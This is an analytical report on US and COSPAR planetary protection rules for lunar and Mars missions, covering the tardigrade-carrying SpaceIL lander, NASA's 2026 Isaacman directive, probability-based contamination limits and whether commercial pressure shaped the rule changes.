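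According to the National Academies, SpaceIL, SpaceX and NASA did not know the tardigrades were aboard the lander. NASA had supplied a laser reflector for the lander and helped with tracking and communications, so it had some leverage over the mission.

The FAA had also reviewed the lander as part of licensing the launch. SpaceIL applied in February 2018 and received a favourable determination that July, according to The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 1)*. The space-law blog Ground Based Space Matters later obtained the determination through a records request, and its post *No Tardigrades Here* reports that the document does not mention the animals. SpaceIL had described its mission as Category II, and the FAA had planned to verify its "contamination control measures" before launch. Any checks that followed did not reveal the tardigrades. The public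 found out about them in August 2019, four months after the crash, because Spivack told Wired.

The Review Board thought the government would probably have "readily granted" a payload licence if the foundation had reported the organisms. This is almost certainly right, since Category II set no limit on what a lander could carry. NASA's inventory form listed epoxies and Kapton tape as examples of ordinary spacecraft materials.

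NASA has since relaxed its approach to such cargo. Its 2022 standard requires no biological inventory from lunar missions, and in 2026 Benardini and colleagues said that biological payloads were not a concern for compliance. A few thousand tardigrades also weigh far less than 1 kg. Someone who hid the same animals on a lander bound for the same plain today would probably break none of NASA's contamination rules, but might still break the law by concealing the animals from the FAA.

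The concealment was the more serious problem, because it took the decision away from the regulators. The Review Board wanted sanctions to "hold the root perpetrator accountable" instead of extra checks for everyone, because a launch company cannot practically check every payload for biological material, especially if a customer falsifies the paperwork. That seems fair, since another reporting requirement would not have stopped someone who had already decided to conceal the material.

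But punishment works only if someone discovers the breach and has the legal power to penalise it. Spivack revealed this breach himself, and the published accounts cited here report no penalty against him or the foundation. The Space Review compares the case with that of Swarm Technologies, which launched four small satellites in 2018 after the Federal Communications Commission had refused it a licence. The commission had clear authority and fined Swarm $900,000. A few weeks later Swarm raised $25 million in a funding round that relied on the launch, so even this fine may have been a tolerable business expense.

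### How launch licensing checks a private mission

The FAA's payload review is the main check on a US company flying to the Moon without NASA's involvement. The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 2)* describes how the process worked in 2019. The payload's owner told the FAA about the payload's physical characteristics, orbit, hazardous materials and planned operations. The FAA consulted the Defense and State departments and other agencies, sometimes including NASA, about whether the launch would endanger public safety, property, national security, foreign policy or the country's international obligations. It approved the payload unless the review raised a concern. The FAA could not order the owner to follow a voluntary standard such as COSPAR's. But an owner who promised to follow one had to report any material change, and knowingly hiding a material fact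 could bring civil or criminal penalties.

It is uncertain how far this process can enforce planetary protection. The blog Ground Based Space Matters argues that Congress gave the FAA power to stop a dangerous launch but not to regulate what a payload does afterwards, and notes that the agency's list of required information did not mention contamination. If the blog is right, a company could refuse to provide an organic inventory and still get its licence. The Space Review's account gives more weight to international obligations, which the FAA's rules required it to consider.

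NASA acts only as an adviser here. NASA (2022) said that it would continue to offer expertise through the FAA's launch reviews, and that government work on a national planetary protection strategy had paused until the executive branch authorised it to restart. Outsiders may hear little about these consultations. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) was already out in prepublication form when its committee learned that the FAA, NASA and SpaceX had consulted about the first Falcon Heavy launch.

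### Commercial landers and the 2025 forms

Since 2021, commercial landers carrying NASA instruments have landed in both of COSPAR's surface zones. Intuitive Machines' Odysseus landed at about 80°S in February 2024, just inside the Category IIb zone. Firefly's Blue Ghost landed at about 19°N in March 2025, well within the Category IIa zone.

NASA's procedural requirement applies to contractors only as far as their contracts specify. It makes the lead partner on a joint mission responsible for showing compliance, and NASA settles during negotiations which partner leads. Depending on its contract, a company that leads its own mission may owe NASA only the "reasonable efforts" that the agency expects of anyone it supports.

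NASA issued two new lunar forms in May 2025. One itemises bulk organic materials, with their uses and amounts. The other covers the period after launch and the end of the mission, mostly through yes-or-no questions with room for further details. According to NASA's *New Lunar Reporting Forms Now Available to Fulfill Reporting Requirements* (2025), the forms also standardise reporting for missions on which several payloads share a ride. Purely commercial missions may use them in a voluntary review.

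In response to comments from commercial providers, NASA changed the first form and shortened the second before releasing them. This was a sensible way to involve industry because it reduced the work without changing the written requirement. The second form could still produce reports with too little detail. NASA's standard calls for an inventory of the volatiles a lander has released or still holds, and a "yes" without details would not provide one.

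### What the 2024 workshop found

NASA had already asked whether it was collecting the right information. About 60 people from its centres and from industry met for a workshop on organic inventories on 27 and 28 February 2024, and Seasly and Benardini (2024) reported the results to the National Academies the next month in *NASA Planetary Protection*. Participants found that most scientists had been unaware of the inventories, and of the samples of spacecraft materials that NASA archives from missions to places such as Mars. They also concluded that the existing requirements added only "marginal value" to future science.

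These two findings are probably related, since researchers can't use records they have never heard of. As of 2020, nobody had organised the inventories for easy use, and participants thought a common repository would help. Low use is therefore poor evidence that the information is worthless, and it is no evidence of whether contamination does harm.

The Office of Planetary Protection planned to develop performance-based requirements, which would set a goal for limiting harmful organic contamination and let missions decide how to meet it. Such requirements are difficult to develop without knowing which compounds do harm. Seasly and Benardini's slide on contaminants of concern listed spores and living organisms under biology, but had three question marks under molecules.

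A 1968 study by Robert Lyle considered several ways of recording what spacecraft had left on the Moon. The most thorough was a list of every organic compound known to have flown on a lunar payload, with amounts and landing sites. Compiling it for US spacecraft would have cost $1.3 million, or about $11.5 million today. A simpler option was to document one spacecraft of each design in detail and assume that the others carried the same materials. Lyle estimated that this would take one person eight years. By comparison, a company that fills in NASA's form before launch already has the materials list and doesn't have to reconstruct it.

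The workshop also led to work on how contamination varies with lander size. In a June 2026 presentation, NASA (2026) sorted landers into four classes, ranging from small commercial landers to Starship, which has its own class. The Apollo lander and Blue Origin's larger Blue Moon fall in between. NASA aimed to estimate each class's organic contamination and effects on the landing site to within an order of magnitude. If the estimates hold up, NASA could set looser requirements for small landers and stricter ones for Starship, which would match the hazard from exhaust better than rules based on latitude do.

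### Artemis reports and planned crashes

Compliance was easy for Artemis II because a crewed flight around the Moon without a landing needs documents but no inventory. The first crew to land near the south pole will need a full inventory, which will make compliance much harder because the materials will be spread across the cargo, the crew's supplies and equipment from several companies.

Orbiters are a growing gap in reporting because they need no organic inventory. In October 2026, David reported in *Can we protect historic sites on the moon* that controlled crashes were becoming an attractive way to dispose of lunar orbiters and rocket stages as traffic increased. NASA has been studying alternatives, such as stable orbits where dead spacecraft could stay, as well as ways to predict where a spacecraft in a decaying orbit would crash.

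A controlled crash, unlike an uncontrolled one, lets the operator choose a site far from the polar ice and the Apollo landings, but it still leaves the whole spacecraft on the surface. NASA's standard assigns lunar categories according to whether a mission orbits, flies past or lands, and its lunar criteria do not mention planned crashes. A project must describe how the mission will end when it requests a category, so NASA could fairly easily close the gap, at least for its own missions, by treating a planned crash as a landing.

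### No public audits or sanctions

No completed organic inventory for a lander flown since 2021 appears to be public. There also seems to be no published audit of a lunar inventory and no recorded sanction for an incomplete one. NASA has been more open about earlier flights. According to a 2019 article in The Space Review, its website linked to compliance documents for older lunar missions, including the Ranger and Surveyor probes of the 1960s and the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter.

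NASA has the power to audit. Under its 2021 requirement, project managers must give the planetary protection officer access to spacecraft, facilities and documents, and the officer can run independent tests. Most of these powers are designed for counting microbes, which lunar missions do not have to do. In their January 2026 update, Benardini and colleagues recorded independent verification for ESCAPADE, a Mars mission, but mentioned only reports and planning for Artemis II and III. A useful audit of a lunar lander would compare the inventory with the materials list and the propellant records. This would cost little, since the list and records already exist.

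The consequences of a breach are also mild. A NASA project that departs from its plan reports the departure and is expected to agree on a remedy with the Office. An outside partner could lose NASA's support, but there is no public example of NASA withdrawing it over a lunar report.

### The March 2026 briefing

On 25 March 2026, Benardini and colleagues told the National Academies' planetary protection committee that the pace and complexity of lunar exploration were "starting to call into question the value and intent of reporting". They pointed to missions that combine orbiting, landing and spacewalks, carry crew, cargo and payloads, and involve NASA, its partners and private companies.

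The main difficulty was doubt about whether anyone would benefit from the information, rather than the cost of reporting it. According to the same slide, missions already had the information in their materials lists, cargo manifests, packing lists and contamination analyses. The presenters gave one reason beyond pure science for reporting it: organic contamination could introduce impurities into ice that people hope to turn into water or fuel. Companies that want to mine the ice may therefore need to know what earlier landers left there.

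More traffic makes the records harder to keep but more useful. A chemist can probably guess where an odd compound came from if three landers have visited a region, but not if 30 have. If NASA stopped collecting reports because there were too many missions to document, that would be erosion, since frequent landings add to the contamination and provide no evidence that it is harmless.

The presenters suggested, as a question, that a programme might report its organic materials in full for the first mission and only the differences for later ones. They did not propose ending the reporting. Their suggestion resembles Lyle's cheaper option from 1968, but improves on it because each later mission would still declare what had changed.

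Reporting only changes from an earlier lander's list could work well for hardware. Two landers built to the same design carry mostly the same adhesives, paints and plastics, so repeating the full list adds little. However, a scientist would need the first report and every later change to reconstruct what the tenth lander carried, so an error or a confidential entry in the first report would affect all the others. This approach is less suitable for exhaust, because the amount released depends on the landing site, the descent and the fuel left in the tanks. These vary even between identical landers, so each mission would still need its own figures.

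## NASA's 2026 directive to revise the rules for every body it explores

On 29 September 2026, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, ordered a review of the contamination rules for every world the agency explores. His directive mostly concerned Mars and did not directly change any lunar requirement. Its central limit applies only to living organisms, which are not the main concern on the Moon. If NASA made that limit its only rule for lunar missions, those missions would not have to provide any record of their plastics or exhaust.

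### What Isaacman ordered

*Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman* (Cowing, 2026), on the news site Astrobiology.com, reproduces the full text of the directive, a memo to NASA staff. Isaacman began with the prospect of sending people to Mars in the near future. He argued that contamination rules should reflect current science and the practical plans of the missions they cover, and that NASA's existing policies came from "a different era". He wrote that a modern framework would let the agency explore faster and produce more science while "appropriately avoiding harmful contamination".

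His orders were short:

- NASA would immediately begin returning to a limit of at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of contamination per mission, as a baseline during the review.
- Missions actively searching for evidence of life would keep the existing requirements that suited their investigations.
- The planetary protection officer would assess the requirements for all bodies and recommend changes by December 2026.
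- NASA would consult partners such as COSPAR "as appropriate", without assuming any commitments or timetable.

The exception for life-seeking missions should keep a rover clean enough that it does not detect its own microbes, but microbes from an earlier lander could also mislead it. If that lander had no instruments for finding life, the main safeguard would be the probability limit, whose effectiveness depends heavily on how well NASA can calculate the probability.

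Isaacman gave no figures for what the current rules cost. The European Space Agency estimated in April 2026 that protective measures accounted for up to about 5% of the cost of its Rosalind Franklin Mars rover mission and less than 1% for its Trace Gas Orbiter, according to *Towards Crewed Missions* (Blizovsky, 2026), a Hebrew article on the science site Hayadan. Rosalind Franklin will search for signs of life, so a NASA mission like it would keep the existing requirements. The savings on robotic missions would have to come from spacecraft that probably cost less to protect.

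### From counting spores to modelling a probability

Engineers building a Mars lander currently work to a fixed limit on microbes. *Enabling Mars Exploration Through a Risk Informed Decision Framework* (Benardini, Lalime and Spry, 2026), presented to COSPAR's panel, illustrates this with a Category IVa mission, which lands on Mars without looking for life. The general aim of avoiding harmful contamination becomes a limit of 500,000 spores, with a separate, lower limit for exposed surfaces. The team might meet the 500,000-spore limit partly by baking a rover's wiring at 150 °C for 25 hours.

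Under a probability limit, a team can combine whatever measures it likes, provided it can show that the overall risk is low enough. NASA's model for Mars starts from an equation it used for the Viking landers of the 1970s:

P_c = Σ N₀ × P_s × P_r × P_g

Here P_c is the probability of contaminating Mars, and N₀ is the number of organisms aboard before sterilisation. P_s is the chance that an organism survives sterilisation, P_r the chance that it gets out of the spacecraft, and P_g the chance that it grows on Mars. The sum allows for groups of organisms with different chances. Strictly, the formula gives the expected number of organisms that grow, but for very small values this is almost the same as a probability.

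The table compares the two kinds of rule using invented probabilities. Suppose a lander starts with 5 million spores and each spore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting out.

| Treatment | Spores left | Assumed chance of growth | P_c | Under 500,000-spore limit? | Under 1 in 10,000 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating kills 90% | 500,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20,000 | Yes | Yes |
| None | 5 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2,000 | No | No |
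| None | 5 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 20,000 | No | Yes |
| Heating kills 90% | 500,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2,000 | Yes | No |

In the third row, the team skips sterilisation and still meets the limit because it assumes that growth is ten times less likely. If good evidence supports that assumption, the old rule required unnecessary work. The fourth row shows the opposite case, in which the spore count is falsely reassuring. The probability limit handles both cases better, but only if the growth estimate is right, and an inspector can't check that estimate by swabbing the spacecraft, as they can with a spore count.

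The approach has already been used for icy moons, where COSPAR limits the chance of contaminating a hidden ocean to 1 in 10,000. Benardini and colleagues divide the work there so that the mission team estimates what it controls, such as trajectory and reliability, and NASA's scientists estimate what happens after the hardware reaches the surface. This division would be sensible for Mars too, since a mission team has an interest in a low growth estimate.

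Crewed missions are the hardest case because people carry trillions of microbes and can't be sterilized with heat. With 10 trillion microbes aboard, each organism's combined chance of release and growth would have to average no more than 1 in 10¹⁷. Benardini and colleagues consider the current prescriptive rules insufficient for crews and for very large robotic spacecraft. In January 2026, their slide on crewed missions still had a question mark beside the contamination goal and "TBD" beside everything that followed from it.

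### Where the 1 in 10,000 figure came from

Isaacman says COSPAR chose its original threshold "simply" because of what dry-heat sterilisation could achieve in the 1960s. The timeline in the January presentation supports his dating, since it shows COSPAR establishing the 1 in 10,000 figure in 1964, but it gives no reason for the choice.

The Viking equation gives some reason to doubt this. Heat sterilisation affects P_s, but contamination also depends on whether organisms escape and multiply. The technology could have determined the limit by itself only if COSPAR assumed that every surviving organism would do both, or if the original limit applied to organisms aboard the spacecraft. COSPAR may well have considered what engineers could achieve, but this evidence does not support the word "simply".

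The figure's origin also matters less than Isaacman implied. Even if COSPAR based the number on the ovens of the 1960s, that would not show whether it was too strict or too lenient, and he kept it as the baseline anyway. The figure was also examined, as the timeline includes a 1970 Space Science Board report with values between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

He had better support for calling the change a return. According to the same timeline, NASA brought COSPAR a simpler system in 1984 that replaced the probability calculation with mission categories and spore counts.

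### A stricter limit or a lighter burden?

Isaacman also wrote that "our objective is to further reduce this threshold", which could mean making the limit either stricter or looser. Read literally, it means permitting a smaller chance of contamination. A limit of 1 in 100,000, for example, would require missions to be ten times safer. Blizovsky reports the aim literally, as a plan to lower the threshold later.

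The wording is ambiguous, but the rest of the memo suggests that a lighter burden is more likely. Isaacman wanted NASA to explore faster and prepare for crewed missions, and a stricter limit would be even harder for those missions to meet. He also complained that the rules had become more conservative over time.

His grounds for changing the threshold were current science, reliability data and "NASA's goals". Science and reliability data belong mainly in the estimate of risk. If researchers find that microbes are less likely to grow on Mars than they thought, the estimated probability of growth, P_g, falls and more missions meet the same threshold. The threshold is the risk NASA is willing to accept, which could change with the agency's goals even without new evidence. Raising the threshold for that reason would be erosion.

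### COSPAR's Mars proposal on the same day

COSPAR's Panel on Planetary Protection endorsed a proposed probability limit for Mars on the day the directive appeared. *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update* (Cowing, 2026) reproduces the panel's announcement. The proposal followed a year of consultation, including workshops and sessions at COSPAR's 2026 assembly in Florence. It still needed approval from COSPAR's Bureau.

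The proposal uses the same 1 in 10,000 figure but is narrower than Isaacman's order. Isaacman asked for recommendations on every body and wanted to move NASA away from the prescriptive rules. The proposal covers only Mars and keeps those rules, so a mission could either model its contamination or follow the existing procedures. This seems better for a small team, which may find it easier to clean a spacecraft than to defend a model of Martian dust.

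COSPAR would also count contamination over a 50-year "period of biological exploration", the time during which its rules protect a world for the study of possible life. Isaacman set no period for his baseline. He wrote that NASA was reaching the end of the original 50-year period, but also that the period was later extended to 50 years from launch. If the period starts with each launch, a mission leaving in 2028 would have to protect Mars until 2078.

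This could become the most important detail for Mars. NASA's planetary protection office already considers the period over for the Moon, which is one reason it requires no reports on microbes there. Isaacman did not declare the period over for Mars, but doing so would remove much of the case for limiting microbes on spacecraft sent there.

The shared date does not show that COSPAR endorsed the directive. The reproduced copy of COSPAR's announcement mentions the directive only in a link to Cowing's post. NASA had presented the probability approach to the same panel in January, so the two proposals probably drew on some of the same work.

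### M-FORCE and the December deadline

NASA needs better estimates of release, survival and growth before it can apply a probability limit to Mars with much confidence. The National Academies' planetary protection committee held an expert meeting in June 2026 to help NASA rank the factors involved, according to Astrobiology's *Committee on Planetary Protection (CoPP) (Virtual Meeting June 1-2, 2026)* (2026). In August, NASA invited outside experts to join M-FORCE, a temporary team that would run from September to November.

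NASA asked the team to re-estimate those probabilities using more than 60 years of data on Mars, and to examine whether the cleaning methods inherited from the Viking missions are effective. The assignment covered orbiters and Category IVa landers, but not the Moon.

*M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection* (Cowing, 2026) lists eight outside members, six of them from universities or research institutes. None came from a launch company or an industry association, unlike some members of the 2019 Review Board. One member, the lawyer David Fidler, co-chairs the National Academies' planetary protection committee. He also served on the committee that reviewed the Board's work, according to the Academies' *Committee on Planetary Protection (CoPP)*. M-FORCE is therefore better placed than the Board to notice a weak argument, though a NASA steering committee guides its work.

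Isaacman issued his order before the team had reported. NASA followed the same sequence with its July 2020 lunar directive, but the problem is milder this time because COSPAR's panel had reached the same baseline after consulting scientists. Adopting a limit first is also less serious than removing a duty first, as long as missions keep following the spore rules until the new estimates are ready. The memo does not make clear whether they must.

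In late October, the team was due to give its findings to Isaacman within weeks. NASA had promised in August to publish a report, and by October it was saying it would release the findings "once approved". As of 5 December, NASA did not appear to have published the findings or the recommendations for all bodies.

Few scientists seem to have commented publicly on the directive. Cowing (2026), in *Possible News From The Committee on Astrobiology and Planetary Sciences Meeting*, expected another Academies committee to discuss it at its meeting from 6 to 8 October, but no published conclusion from that meeting appears to address it. Blizovsky asked how anyone would check the models in practice.

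That summer, the executive summary in Astrobiology's *MEPAG Hybrid Meeting #43* (2026), from a group of scientists that advises NASA on Mars exploration, had warned of a different problem, a ten-year gap in opportunities to compete for science missions and instruments. It attributed the gap to changes to the Mars programme and an uncertain budget, and did not mention planetary protection. This is some evidence that lighter contamination rules are not the main way to get more science from Mars.

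### What the directive means for the Moon

For lunar missions, P_g is zero because nothing from Earth can grow on the Moon, so P_c is also zero. A lander would therefore meet the 1 in 10,000 limit however many microbes it carried, even if it vented tonnes of exhaust beside a polar crater.

Lunar missions must inventory organic materials and exhaust. These inventories include no microbe count that a model could replace, and the directive does not cancel them.

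The risk is that NASA will treat a rule about microbes as its whole framework. The July 2020 lunar directive had a similar flaw, since it required polar missions to list biological material but did not cover their exhaust. The exception for missions seeking life would not apply to a mission studying the chemistry of polar ice. The Outer Space Treaty might not stop NASA either, because it leaves "harmful contamination" undefined, as the agency's own guidance notes (excerpted in Cowing, 2026, *NASA Planetary Protection Handbook*).

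A quantitative approach could also improve the lunar rule. NASA could limit how much exhaust a mission may send into a particular crater, or how much the mission may alter a planned measurement of the ice. The Office of Planetary Protection is already modeling engine plumes, vented gas and how long organics stay on lunar ground. Before NASA could base a limit on these models, researchers would have to decide how much contamination spoils a measurement, and December is a very early deadline for that.

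### The fate of NPR 8715.24

NASA's main planetary protection requirement, NPR 8715.24, was due to expire on 24 September 2026, five days before the directive appeared. NASA does not appear to have announced an extension or replacement. The requirement probably remains in force, though the public evidence for this is indirect.

NASA had planned a fairly modest revision. By December 2025 it intended to combine the robotic and crewed rules in one document, according to the National Academies. In March, Benardini and colleagues called this "something that can be solved today" and said the revision would also include editorial changes and minor technical updates. They hoped to have a draft ready for internal review in about four to six months, between late July and late September. Even if they met that schedule, NASA would have little or no time to finish the revision before the old requirement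 expired.

NASA says in an undated notice on the *NODIS Library*, its website for directives, that it has paused revisions, except for urgent matters, while it reviews all its directives. It says that previously issued directives "remain in effect", but does not specify whether this includes those past their expiry date. Isaacman's reference to "existing requirements" for missions that search for life also suggests that NASA treats the old rules as current.

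The detailed lunar reporting requirements are in a separate 2022 technical standard, which has no expiry date in NASA's list of documents. But NASA wrote that standard to accompany NPR 8715.24, so if the NPR lapsed, missions would still be unsure who had to approve their categories and reports. A one-line extension would have avoided the uncertainty. The delay also leaves crewed lunar missions without a procedural requirement for longer.

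### The executive order and Ignition

The directive came as the White House was pushing NASA to move faster. An executive order of 18 December 2025, *Ensuring American Space Superiority*, called for a launch-ready lunar nuclear reactor and the first parts of a permanent lunar outpost by 2030. It also sought at least $50 billion of additional investment in American space markets by 2028, according to the January update by Benardini and colleagues. The aims listed in that update did not include planetary protection.

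Isaacman, a payments entrepreneur who had commanded two private SpaceX flights, had just become NASA administrator. In March 2026, he announced the Ignition initiatives to carry out the president's space policy. *NASA's Ignition Sequence Has Begun* (Cartier, 2026) quotes him urging the agency to "clear away needless obstacles that impede progress". He did not mention contamination rules in that statement, but his later criticism of "procedure-heavy" requirements is consistent with it.

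Ignition also increases the number of missions the rules must cover. The National Academies noted that it would speed up NASA and commercial flights to the Moon and add robotic missions to Mars, including one that would deploy helicopters. Their planetary protection committee expected NASA to apply the existing lunar categories to more missions, and saw the lunar programme as a chance to develop methods for Mars.

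Isaacman generally set short deadlines. SpacePolicyOnline's *Isaacman Wants to Restore NASA's Core Competencies* reports that an earlier directive on NASA's workforce gave senior staff 30 or 60 days to act and was explicitly meant to fulfil the executive order. The planetary protection directive does not cite the order.

Politics can explain only part of the change, because COSPAR's year of consultation on Mars began around September 2025, about three months before the executive order and Isaacman's arrival. The political push more plausibly explains what Isaacman added: an immediate start, a December deadline and a review that included the Moon.

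## Competing explanations of why the lunar rules changed

The lunar rules changed between 2019 and 2021 for more than one reason. Scientific evidence explains fairly well which parts of the Moon NASA and COSPAR chose for lighter rules, and the Artemis schedule best explains why NASA acted when it did. Companies helped start the review, but there is little evidence that they shaped the lunar rule itself. The reorganisation of NASA's planetary protection office probably had the least effect on whether the rules became lighter or stricter.

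The four explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Timing | Place | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific correction | After new findings or a completed review | Lighter rules where contamination does least harm | Lighter or stricter, depending on the findings |
| Commercial influence | After companies press for change | Lighter rules where companies want to go | Lighter |
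| Political schedule | Ahead of a planned mission, whether or not the evidence is ready | Wherever the planned missions are going | Lighter or simpler for those missions |
| Reorganisation inside NASA | Soon after the office moves or its leadership changes | Every world alike | Clearer procedures, with no particular reason for lighter duties |

The explanations have to account for three decisions: NASA's lunar directive of July 2020, COSPAR's revision of June 2021, and NASA's return to COSPAR's categories that September. An explanation that covers only the first is incomplete, because within 15 months NASA had restored most of what it had cut.

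### Scientific correction

Over several decades, the lunar rules have roughly followed the science. COSPAR put lunar missions in Category I after the Apollo samples convinced scientists that the Moon was sterile, and it began requiring the inventory in 2008 after scientists found evidence of polar ice. The second change made the rules stricter, so pressure from companies or politicians would not easily explain it.

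NASA's choice of which places to exempt in 2020 also makes some scientific sense. The Review Board and the National Academies both thought that some lunar landings might need no planetary protection requirements, and the Academies expected solid materials to contaminate only the ground near a spacecraft. But NASA's exemption went further than this agreement. It also ended the recording of exhaust, although nobody had shown that exhaust from an equatorial landing was harmless at the poles.

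The main problem with the scientific explanation is timing. NASA issued the directive before anyone had completed the recommended study, and did not cite a recent discovery. The argument for treating most of the Moon differently was also old. COSPAR's panel had discussed a record-keeping rule for the shadowed regions alone as early as 2004. NASA could have made much the same case in any year after 2008, so science does not explain why it did so in 2020.

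COSPAR consulted researchers before it acted, and its 2021 rule fits the evidence better. Renewed interest in lunar missions prompted its review, rather than any new finding about contamination, but the science limited how far COSPAR could relax the rule. The timing isn't much of a criticism, since there is little reason to refine a rule about landings when hardly anyone is landing. The National Academies observed that countries had found it relatively easy to agree on science-based guidelines when only a few of them explored the solar system, mostly with government robots.

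### Commercial influence and the standard for capture

Undue commercial influence over rules is usually called regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971 by arguing that industries acquire regulation and use it for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. The capture suspected in the Moon's case is of a different kind, often called corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced.

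Writing in ProMarket, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter says that regulatory capture happens when regulation consistently moves away from serving the public and towards serving the companies it covers. He developed this definition with David Moss of Harvard Business School. Capture can range from weak to strong. Because people disagree about the public interest, Carpenter suggests judging it by the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld.

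For NASA, the result of that test is mixed. Congress has told the agency to encourage commercial spaceflight, so making exploration easier for companies is part of its legal mandate. But the United States has also ratified the Outer Space Treaty, which requires it to avoid harmful contamination, and a lighter rule can encourage commercial spaceflight without meeting that duty.

Someone who alleges capture has three things to show:

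1. what the public interest requires, in terms specific enough that other people could prove them wrong;
2. that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted;
3. that companies deliberately pushed for the change, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

A motive is not enough, and neither is the fact that a company benefited.

It is reasonable to think the public interest requires lunar missions to record whatever could confuse later studies of the polar ice, and little else. On that view, NASA did no harm by ending the list of solid materials for equatorial landers, but it moved away from the public interest when it stopped recording exhaust and dropped the organic inventory at the poles.

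It is much less clear whether the change moved the rules towards what companies wanted, because companies gained so little. The National Academies pointed out that developers already have to provide basic information, such as a master equipment list, to get launch approval from NASA or the FAA.

Commercial influence on the rule should be easiest to see at the poles, where companies hoped to mine ice. Space agencies were also interested in the poles. According to the National Academies, a group of agencies reported in August 2020 that as many as seven of them were planning more than a dozen lunar missions in the next five years, many of them to the poles. If the companies had written the rule for their own convenience, they would probably have exempted the poles first, but NASA kept the poles under the rule and exempted almost everywhere else.

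NASA's treatment of the poles is weak evidence against regulatory capture, because the only duty it kept there was paperwork. A company landing a robot beside the ice for NASA would have had very little to list, and so no reason to fight the rule. If NASA had closed some craters to landings or limited exhaust near them, and had kept that rule when companies objected, the evidence would be much stronger.

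There is good evidence that industry pushed for the review as a whole. Mike Gold of Maxar had chaired the industry-dominated committee that first proposed it. The agendas NASA published in the Board's report show that Gold presented the committee's recommendation at the Board's first in-person meeting, just before a briefing on the National Academies' 2018 report. Board members later toured SpaceX and Lockheed Martin, each of which employed a member of the Board. By July 2020, Gold was a senior NASA official promoting the new directives.

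The Board heard from university scientists, a State Department official who spoke on the Outer Space Treaty, and a member of the minority staff of the House science committee, as well as from industry. More importantly, industry's efforts were mostly about Mars. The recommendation that Gold presented named Mars but not the Moon, and no public document appears to record a company asking NASA to drop the lunar inventory. The closest link to industry is the Board's remark that dividing up the Moon could make exploration simpler for both private and government missions.

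The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* finds no accepted way to measure how much influence amounts to capture, or to decide whether a single, slightly weakened rule would be enough. It also warns that people often infer capture from a regulatory failure. Both points apply to the directive. Its inventory was badly designed, but that doesn't show who wanted the design.

The theory also fits NASA poorly because it assumes that the regulator and the industry are separate. NASA writes contamination rules for its own missions as well as for companies working with it, so it could relax rules it found inconvenient without a company persuading it to. There is good evidence that commercial interests influenced what NASA chose to review, but their effect on the lunar rule is unproven and was probably small.

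### A comparison with the icy moons

The icy moons of the outer planets help test the commercial explanation because companies have almost no stake in them. If the Board had wanted lighter rules mainly for commercial reasons, it should have been much less interested in relaxing the rules for those moons.

The Board also wanted lighter rules for missions to Europa and Enceladus. It called the limits "unnecessarily conservative", arguing that very few microbes aboard a spacecraft could survive and multiply in those moons' oceans. It thought modern biochemistry could readily distinguish native life from microbes brought from Earth, and it objected that the limits could raise costs and delay missions.

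Private organizations did have a small stake. Pete Worden of the Breakthrough Foundation spoke to the Board about plans for a mission to Enceladus or Europa, and aerospace contractors build spacecraft for NASA's scientific missions. But nobody expected to sell resources from Enceladus. The Board's preference for lighter rules extended well beyond places where companies hoped to make money, so commerce doesn't fully explain it.

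COSPAR then tightened its default rules for icy bodies. Under the previous policy, only Europa and Enceladus were firmly in the stricter categories, while other icy bodies were unclassified or in Category II with special conditions. In the 2026 edition, COSPAR defines an icy world as a nearly round body whose outer layer is mostly water ice. Orbiters and flybys there are now in Category III by default, and landers are in Category IV.

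A mission can still qualify for Category II, but its team must show that there is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance, over 1,000 years, of any part of the spacecraft reaching an environment warmer than −28 °C. No known organism from Earth can reproduce below that temperature. Researchers studying the European mission JUICE, for example, calculated that material would take at least 7,000 years to reach warm enough ice inside Jupiter's moon Ganymede, under a range of crash conditions. COSPAR cites this as the kind of calculation that justifies Category II.

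One part of the revision made the rule narrower. The old policy's trigger for concern was liquid water, but some salty water stays liquid below −40 °C and is still uninhabitable because so little of it is available to organisms. COSPAR therefore made temperature the trigger instead. The revision thus tightened one part of the rule and narrowed another, with a scientific reason for each, as one would expect if the scientific explanation is correct.

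Missions to the icy worlds start with stricter requirements and can qualify for lighter ones with evidence. NASA's lunar directive did the reverse, exempting most of the Moon and leaving the categories open to change if new information emerged.

The pace was different too. While preparing its 2024 edition, COSPAR's panel put off changes for the outer solar system until researchers had published their results and reached full consensus. It discussed the icy-worlds proposal at meetings in London and Cologne and endorsed the text in October 2025. The new rules do not apply to missions already under way or in advanced development, so practical considerations had some influence even here.

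The comparison cannot separate the effect of commerce from other differences. An ocean where microbes from Earth might multiply needs stricter rules than a sterile Moon, and nobody has set a date for landing people on Europa. The comparison is better evidence that COSPAR was willing to make rules stricter even though a NASA review had called for lighter ones.

### The Artemis schedule

The schedule explanation accounts best for NASA's timing. According to the National Academies, a presidential memorandum of December 2017 had called for the long-term exploration and use of the Moon. By 2020, NASA was aiming for a crewed landing in 2024. Its two directives that July covered the Moon and crewed missions to Mars, the places where it planned to send people. They did not cover the icy moons or asteroids, although the Board had recommended changes for both.

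The schedule may also help explain why NASA dropped the organic inventory at the poles, a decision that makes little scientific sense. NASA planned to land its crew near the south pole, and the Academies had already warned that an organic inventory would be impractical at a crewed base. This explanation is an inference, since NASA does not seem to have given it. However, the directive also gave crews a new duty to account for their waste, which would be odd if NASA was trying to make crewed landings easier.

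NASA needed new rules for the crewed programme because its 2017 requirements covered only robotic missions. This was a good reason to issue a lunar rule before the landing, but it does not explain why NASA also relaxed the requirements for robotic landers, or why it could not wait a few months for the Academies' study.

NASA's return to COSPAR's categories in September 2021 is harder to explain this way, because the agency still intended to land a crew at the south pole. But the restored requirements applied only to robotic missions, so NASA brought back the organic inventory without applying it to its own crewed landing. A new administration had taken office that January, which might have made the return easier, though no published account cited here connects the two.

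### Reorganisation inside NASA

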